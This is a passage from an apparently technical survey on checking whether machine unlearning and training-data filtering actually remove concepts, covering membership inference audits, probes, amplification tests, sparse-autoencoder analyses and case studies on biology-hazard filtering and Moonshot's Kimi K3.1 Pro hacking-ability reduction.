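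The same calculation can be applied to the ORT results of Ye and colleagues, whose ordinary and spelled-out questions test the same facts. With refusal training, whether the model was meant to forget the person changed the score by 7.5 points on average, while the form of the question changed it by 36.5. For NPO the figures were 26.5 and 15.5, so NPO came closer to the intended target. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* tests combinations of the language used for unlearning and the language of the question, and also varies the language of the answer.

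A crossed test can detect a shortcut only if somebody has thought of it. If every item on the target topic contained the name "Challenger", the results would show an effect of topic alone even if the model had lost only the name. Adding the name as a third factor would double the number of groups to eight, and crossing ten two-valued features would require 1,024 groups.

### New members of the same concept

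A simpler check is to test the model on examples of the concept that the developer kept out of the forget set. This can detect a model that has only memorized refusals to the questions in that set, but the result depends heavily on where the held-out examples come from.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain why for ordinary classifiers. They consider all functions whose expected error on a data source is at most some small ε. Any two of them make nearly identical predictions on new data from the same source, so testing on such data can't show which one a network has learned. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have passed a test on new levels that still had the coin at the right-hand end.

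The chess developer has the same problem. All seven candidate concepts cover every English chess question, including the ones held back for testing. The held-back questions can show whether the algorithm generalized beyond the list, but not which concept it generalized to. French chess prose, or any other text that some of the candidates cover and others don't, could show that. Worst-case scoring over paraphrases makes the test stricter, but only for the kinds of variation in the paraphrases.

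### Membership inference

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether a particular example was in its training data. A model's predictions are often more confident on examples it was trained on. The attack is a suitable check for data deletion, which aims to produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the listed examples.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned this into a test of the guarantee. In the main experiment, they set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images as candidates. In each run, they trained a network on the other images and a random half of the candidates, then made it unlearn that half. An attacker then guessed whether the network had trained on each of 3,000 candidates, skipping the rest. If the deletion were perfect, about half the guesses would be right. The number of right guesses beyond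 that gives a lower bound on ε, which measures how distinguishable the unlearned and retrained models are.

After gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retained images, the audit showed that ε was at least 79.5, whereas a strong guarantee needs a value close to zero. Accuracy alone suggested that the network had nearly forgotten the deleted images, since it classified 59 percent of them correctly, compared with 54 percent of new images. The bound covers about 2,250 deleted images together, so any single image may have left only a slight trace. Another method, which has a proven guarantee for convex losses, had a lower bound of 142.5 on this network, whose loss isn't convex.

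Two methods whose guarantees do apply to such networks had much lower bounds. For one of them, the bound stayed near zero even when the settings allowed an ε of 100,000, which permits almost any leak. The attack may have been too weak to detect a leak. This kind of audit can therefore disprove a claim of deletion but can't prove one.

Membership inference attacks try to tell whether an example was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that such an attack may fail on the listed examples even though the model still knows the concept from other examples. They suggest that a successful attack on unlisted examples of the concept would show that the removal failed. Gao and colleagues consider membership inference irrelevant to forgetting whole classes, so they leave it out of their experiments on that task.

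A lower attack score isn't always better. Yong and colleagues report a score of 81.1 percent for the original CIFAR-10 network and 26.3 percent for one retrained without the class. A method called Amnesiac lowered the score to 4.2 percent. They count lower scores as stronger forgetting, but for data deletion the target is the retrained network's 26.3 percent, and an unusually low score may reveal that someone tried to remove these images.

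The listed examples can also leave traces in inputs that resemble them. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered forgotten images so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. On CIFAR-10, more than 7 percent of the forgotten images had altered versions that the unlearned network recognized more reliably than a retrained network did, which they call residual knowledge. This check can detect a network that has lost only the exact listed images. But a network that had unlearned a whole class by relying on the background of its images could still pass, because tiny pixel changes leave the background in place.

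### What a probe can read

A probe reads a model's internal representation, so it can detect a concept that was suppressed rather than removed, which a test of the model's answers would miss. It can also help show whether the wrong concept was removed. If a probe can still detect the kind of bird but no longer the background, the network has probably lost the background shortcut.

A probe's score has to be compared with the score for a retrained network. Yong and colleagues trained linear probes on CIFAR-10 networks after removing the class "airplane". The first column shows how often the probe identified airplanes, and the second shows how often it identified the other classes. Of these networks, only the original classified any airplane images as "airplane".

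| Network | Forgotten class | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 98.1% |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 23.9% |

A probe score of 70 percent is far above the reference here, but it would have been below the 77 percent that Gao and colleagues found for their retrained network. The score also depends on the readout method. When they assigned each image to the class with the nearest average representation, they got only 47.06 percent from the same network.

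SCRUB's probe score is almost the same as the retrained network's, but SCRUB shifted the average representation of the retained images more than four times as far as retraining did, and partly in the opposite direction. UNSIR's low score on airplanes doesn't count as a success because the probe couldn't identify the other classes either.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* compares a model's representations of the same input before and after unlearning, layer by layer. The representations changed little in the first two thirds of the layers but diverged sharply in the later ones. The paper takes this as evidence that the model still encodes the knowledge and that unlearning mainly changes how the model produces its answer. Similar representations are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't show that a later layer could still use the knowledge.

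A linear probe may also rely on a feature that merely accompanies the concept, as Kumar and colleagues proved, and it may miss information that only a nonlinear classifier can read. Even an accurate probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. On Waterbirds, Lu and Ji found that the background was still readable after methods had greatly reduced the errors it caused.

### Amplifying what remains

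Lu and Ji therefore designed the Association Restoration Test (ART). It strengthens what is left of an association, such as the one between bird and background, and checks whether the network's original final layer responds. The test has three steps.

1. **Find the direction.** For each class c, ART takes the difference between the average representations of its birds on land and on water. It first removes half of the part of each representation that lies along the direction separating the two classes. The result, scaled to length 1, is the direction u_c.
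2. **Discard weak directions.** ART uses a direction only if it separates the two backgrounds clearly enough and there are at least 20 images of each.
3. **Amplify and classify.** If μ_c is the average representation of the class, ART replaces an image's representation h with

$$h' = h + \beta\, u_c u_c^{\top}(h-\mu_c)$$

The standard setting, β = 2, triples the image's component along u_c. If the final layer still relies on the background, the model should misclassify birds in unusual places more often.

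The table gives the results on Waterbirds before and after amplification, averaged over five runs. The figures after amplification are calculated from the reported changes. The lowest accuracy is for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Background errors are mistakes on birds in unusual places. The last three methods are unlearning algorithms that Lu and Ji adapted to remove the association.

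| Method | Lowest accuracy | Background errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% → 4.5% | 53.2% → 89.1% |
| Retraining on balanced groups | 50.3% → 47.3% | 17.3% → 10.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 49.6% → 86.6% |
| SalUn | 20.6% → 7.8% | 34.3% → 73.7% |
| SSD | 36.8% → 16.7% | 32.8% → 75.4% |

Before amplification, SSD had clearly reduced the background errors, but the network could still make them. Balanced retraining was much more resistant to amplification. Control tests with random directions hardly changed the lowest accuracy, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the network.

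A weakness in this evidence is that part of ART's effect may come from moving images towards the other class. On the CelebA dataset of faces, the lowest accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 points when ART removed none of the class direction, 32.2 when it removed half and only 1.9 when it removed all of it. However, movement towards the other class can't be the whole explanation, because amplifying the class direction alone on Waterbirds raised background errors by only 2.5 points, compared with 35.5 for ART.

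Lu and Ji also report inconsistent figures for DFR, a method that retrains only the final layer. With two classes, every mistake on a bird in an unusual place counts as a background error, so the lowest accuracy can't exceed 100 percent minus the rate of these errors. For DFR on Waterbirds, the reported changes imply a background error rate of 55.4 percent after amplification, which would limit the lowest accuracy to 44.6 percent, but they also imply a lowest accuracy of 72.1 percent.

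ART can detect an association that a network no longer shows but can still use. It needs labels for the suspected shortcut, and it may miss associations that are nonlinear or in earlier layers. Developers can also train a network to pass the test. When Lu and Ji retrained only the final layer of the NegGrad+ network on amplified representations, background errors after amplification fell from 86.5 to 23.3 percent.

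### Restoring features from the original network

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for more specific traces. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. They removed the class "bird" from an image network, found the 20 features most specific to birds, and changed each feature's value during use:

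$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{unlearned}})$$

Jang and colleagues tested 12 methods for removing birds from a network, and after most of them the network recognized birds again. They conclude that these methods only suppressed the class. But recognition also returned to more than 95 percent in a network retrained without the birds. They attribute this to the pretraining both networks shared, which used a much larger collection of images.

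The strength of the intervention suggests another explanation. With α set to 10, a feature with a value of 1 in the original network and 0.2 in the unlearned one would be set to 8.2. The test also takes the feature's value from the original network, whereas ART amplifies only what the tested network still contains. Recognition after such a change may therefore reflect the inserted signal more than what the network kept. Only a method that reset whole layers showed no recovery, but those layers may have been unable to use the inserted features.

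*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies suppression in a toy network that stores several features in overlapping directions. Training only the decoder and its biases, which are constants added to the output, makes the network's output for one feature small. The experiment then moves one bias back towards its earlier value and measures how far the output recovers. Because the encoder is fixed, the representation is guaranteed to survive, so the result shows how suppression can work but not how often ordinary unlearning leads to it.

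### Searching for changes nobody suspected

All these checks start from a concept or shortcut that the tester has already named. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what had changed without naming anything in advance. They ran 200 million tokens of general text through a language model before and after RMU removed hazardous knowledge. They then trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one list of features and records how strongly each feature contributes to each model.

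A feature that contributes much less after unlearning may represent something the model lost. Kassem and colleagues used another language model to describe what the texts that most activated each such feature had in common, and to assign the feature a subject. They then compared these subjects with the MMLU subjects on which the unlearned model had become worse. Accuracy was between 92 and 98 percent for three models, compared with 47 percent for random guesses.

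This approach could reveal that a model meant to lose weapons knowledge had also lost ordinary chemistry. It is less likely to reveal the loss of an ability used across subjects, such as answering questions in a certain form, because the comparison used only school and university subjects. It could also miss rare knowledge that hardly appears in the general text. The findings are correlational, and the descriptions may be wrong. Kassem and colleagues found some causal support, since further training on texts that strongly activated the features could partly reverse the damage.

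A feature's association with a subject doesn't prove that the feature holds knowledge of that subject. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) selected features that were more active on cybersecurity texts than on general ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to suppress the corresponding directions and compared the result with that of suppressing random directions.

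| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random features from the autoencoder | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Features selected for cybersecurity | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing random directions alone produced about two thirds of the drop in the cybersecurity score. When Seo and Kim asked for written answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts, the model returned nothing for 91 of them with the selected features suppressed, and nothing for 90 with random directions suppressed. The apparent loss of cybersecurity knowledge was therefore largely a loss of the ability to answer. A test that scores only the choice between four options would not detect this.

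Data attribution estimates which training data an answer depends on. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses an unlearning method that reduces the estimated contribution of the data to be forgotten. One way to estimate this contribution is to mark each owner's training texts with special Unicode characters and measure how strongly the model predicts those marks. Since training could lower one such measure without removing the data's influence, the paper also checks the result with measures that weren't used in training.

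Attribution suits data deletion well because it measures the influence of particular texts. In concept removal, the model may still be able to answer from other texts even if the listed ones contribute little. If the measure also covers unlisted texts, it could help a developer find documents missing from the forget set.

### Asking a person to choose

A developer could also look for the competing interpretations of the examples before deciding what to test. Lee and colleagues developed a method for doing this with classifiers, called DivDis. In their example, every training picture of a cow has grass in the background and every picture of a camel has sand, so the labels could refer to the animal or to the background.

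DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head has to classify the labelled pictures correctly. On a second set of pictures without labels, training pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions by minimizing

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\right)$$

for every pair of heads i and j. Disagreement alone would not be enough, since a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer could be using the same feature. A person then labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, and DivDis keeps the head that fits these labels best.

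Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its usual background. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4 percent accuracy on the worst group. When they chose in the same way between two networks trained without the push for independence, accuracy was only 36.0 percent, because neither network had learned a useful alternative. DivDis doesn't always find a useful alternative either. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for an older method tuned with group labels.

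The idea could help specify a forget set, although these experiments didn't involve unlearning. Of the chess developer's seven candidate concepts, three cover a French question about chess and four don't. Asking the developer whether the model should forget that question would rule out at least three candidates, and three well-chosen questions would always be enough to identify the right one. But the unlabelled texts would have to include French, and the right concept would have to be among the candidates. For dual-use knowledge, the person may also find the deciding cases hard to judge.

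### The test set is also a list

Every check of a model's answers uses a finite set of test items. The chess developer who never thought of French when writing the forget set may not think of it when writing the test either. The older benchmark in Peleg and colleagues' experiments had this kind of gap about the shuttle Challenger.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one only replaces one verification problem with another, since someone must then check that the retrained model lacks the removed knowledge. If the people who choose which documents to leave out overlook French articles about chess, the retrained model will have some knowledge of chess, and an unlearned model with the same knowledge will seem correct.

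If different people write the forget set and the test, they are less likely to share a blind spot, and a crosscoder or DivDis can suggest cases that neither group considered. Test items can also come from real use, so nobody has to imagine the variations. If a reviewer found no failure in 3,000 randomly chosen requests, the failure rate for such requests would be below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The reviewer would still have to decide which answers counted as failures, and the figure wouldn't apply to someone deliberately searching for wordings that bring the knowledge back.

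## Filtering training data for released models

Some developers try to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to remove later. They still have to specify what counts as dangerous. Because the data contain hundreds of millions of documents, developers have to use a word list or a classifier to screen most of them. The filter then defines the concept to remove, as a forget set would. If it doesn't match what the developer meant, the model may train on dangerous documents or miss harmless ones.

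Filtering makes failures easier to diagnose because there is no unlearning algorithm that could have caused them. A model trained from scratch on filtered data is the retraining reference for concept removal, with the filter's decisions used in place of S-full. If the model can still do what the developer wanted to prevent, then either the filter missed relevant data, the model inferred how to do it from material the developer meant to keep, or the test is misleading.

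Developers have disclosed little about their filters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

### A filter built from a forget set

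O'Brien and colleagues built their own filter to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon, and released the code, data and models. They started from the same research papers that serve as the WMDP forget set.

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted key terms such as "pathogen" from the 24,453 documents in the forget set.
2. A simple text search looked for these terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the data without further review, which settled 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents.
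3. A small classifier scored the flagged documents. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 examples: hazardous and general biology documents labelled by experts, and other text labelled by a language model.
4. Documents that scored above a threshold were dropped.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. This removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the documents for a shorter final phase with more specialized text. The weak version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent of the documents.

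These figures imply that the classifier cleared 47 percent of the documents the word list flagged in the final phase (4.40 of every 9.36). If the classifier was right, almost half of those flagged documents were ordinary text. But the 47 percent measures disagreement between the two stages, and the word list's true error rate could be higher or lower because the classifier makes mistakes too. The figure also excludes anything the word list missed, since the classifier never saw those documents. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

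That choice removes many harmless documents when the target is rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 of 400 million documents is hazardous, and that a filter flags 8.42 percent of all documents, including 95 percent of the hazardous ones. It would miss 20,000 hazardous documents and remove about 33.7 million documents, of which only 380,000, or roughly 1 percent, would be hazardous.

The word list alone has the same weakness as a forget set without a retain set. It defines the concept as any text that contains two of the listed terms, which fits every paper on transmissible viruses but may also fit an article on vaccinating chickens. The general biology documents in the classifier's training data work like nearby retained examples, because some of them use the same vocabulary but are labeled as outside the concept.

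### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They first had to change the test, the WMDP biology questions, because a model that knew nothing about the subject could score 46 percent, far above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. They kept only the 868 questions that three other language models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

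The filtered models scored at about chance on that second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with Circuit Breaker, the method that disrupts the internal representations of harmful text. Performance outside biology did not clearly decline.

There is less evidence about neighbouring knowledge. The tests of retained knowledge included high-school and college biology but left out the MMLU questions on virology and medical genomics because these overlap with WMDP. The overlap is a good reason not to count them as unrelated knowledge, but leaving them out means the tests missed the subjects closest to the target. In their Challenger experiments, Peleg and colleagues found the worst losses in the knowledge closest to the target.

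Filtering did much better than Circuit Breaker at keeping the knowledge out. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaker but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. Singh and colleagues had similarly found that unrelated training undid GradDiff. The other models apparently still had the facts and had only stopped expressing them, while the filtered models lacked them.

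Filtering removed the models' knowledge of particular findings, but they could still read a technical passage and draw the right conclusion from it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breaker made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied abstract.

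### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run and modify it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed this material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

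Moonshot then compared the released model with a version put through the same process without the removal. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test, which uses real flaws in the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and other software. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string. It gets three attempts, with no strict limit on time or the amount of text it generates.

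The scores in the middle column are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column is calculated by assuming that every task is equally hard and the three attempts are independent, so a model with a success rate of p per attempt solves 1 − (1 − p)³ of the tasks.

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
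| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 43% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 54% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The score counts the best of three attempts, which hides part of the effect, because a model near the top of the scale can become less reliable and still succeed at least once. Measured per attempt, the removal reduced the gain by a little more than a quarter.

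This result was acceptable by Moonshot's own standard. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", while still giving organizations a tool for finding flaws in their own software. In Moonshot's tests, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent, and the removal lowered K3.1 Pro from above that score to 81 percent. But 81 percent is still a poor result for anyone who hoped that removing the hacking material would eliminate the ability to hack.

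### Missed material or ordinary programming

The filter may have missed some material. Techniques for exploiting software follow regular patterns, like the poison in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, because the same kinds of memory error recur in many programs. A model might therefore learn them from a modest number of leftover articles. Moonshot gave no information about its training data, as Maier points out, so outsiders can't estimate how much the filter missed.

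The model may also have learned some of the material before the filter applied. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro in its Kimi announcement as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so both versions in the comparison presumably began with whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start of training, so their results on fine-tuning may not apply to Kimi. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be for outside developers to restore the abilities that Moonshot weakened.

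A different explanation is that much of hacking is ordinary programming. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which combine many pieces of knowledge that may each be harmless. One of its examples is a model that reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts. The paper argues that a target is harder to remove when it is harder to trace to its sources. Deleting the influence of listed training items is relatively simple, but some abilities don't come from any identifiable set of examples.

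For such abilities, S-full may not exist in any useful form. Even if a developer dropped every article about exploits, the model would still learn from textbooks how programs use memory and from debugging exercises how to diagnose crashes. Dropping those too might weaken the model's hacking ability, but it would ruin the model for writing software.

Moonshot's test probably favours this kind of ability. It gives the model the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract, so the model needs fewer facts about known flaws and more skill at working with code. Even a filter that removed facts very effectively might hardly change the score.

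The two explanations overlap because it isn't always clear what the filter should have caught. Finding the input that makes a program crash is routine maintenance, but it is also the first stage of many attacks. If a model learned to hack from exercises like this, the developer could classify them as security material that the filter missed or as general coding that the filter was right to keep.

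Testing several filters of increasing strictness would help distinguish the two explanations. If hacking scores kept falling while ordinary coding scores stayed level, the looser filters had missed material. If both fell together, the two abilities probably depended on the same data. Moonshot's comparison covers only one level of strictness. The ordinary-programming explanation seems likely to account for more of the remaining 81 percent, because the score rose by almost 48 points over K3 even though Moonshot had filtered both sources it identified. This is only an inference, and the extra training may instead have taught the model to make better use of security knowledge it already had from K3.

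### How far the evidence reaches

Moonshot's comparison is valuable because developers of large models seldom train a second version without the filter. Without the 90.5 percent figure, the rise from 33.3 to 81 percent would have made it look as if the filter had done nothing. But the labels, the data and the test are all Moonshot's own, and the test measures only hacking. O'Brien and colleagues published much more, but their models were about 400 times smaller, and they stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions. Their result is strong evidence that a filter can keep out specialist facts, but weaker evidence about how well filtering works on a model that reasons well enough to reconstruct what was removed.

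A successful filter also doesn't show that unlearning could achieve the same result, because an unlearning algorithm has to undo what the network has already learned, while a filter prevents the network from learning it. A filter's failure is better evidence about unlearning. If a model trained without the flagged documents still has an ability, an algorithm that perfectly removed the influence of those documents would leave it in place too.

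Over-forgetting is also a risk. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize and avoid them. Such a model could write working programs with dangerous flaws, and a coding test that checks only whether the programs work would not detect the flaws.

According to the same paper, developers, like reward designers, will often need several rounds to specify what to remove, as they discover new forms that a harmful ability can take. Each time developers revise a filter, they have to repeat the training that followed the filtering, which for O'Brien and colleagues would be all of pretraining. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can correct the next model but can't recall the released one.
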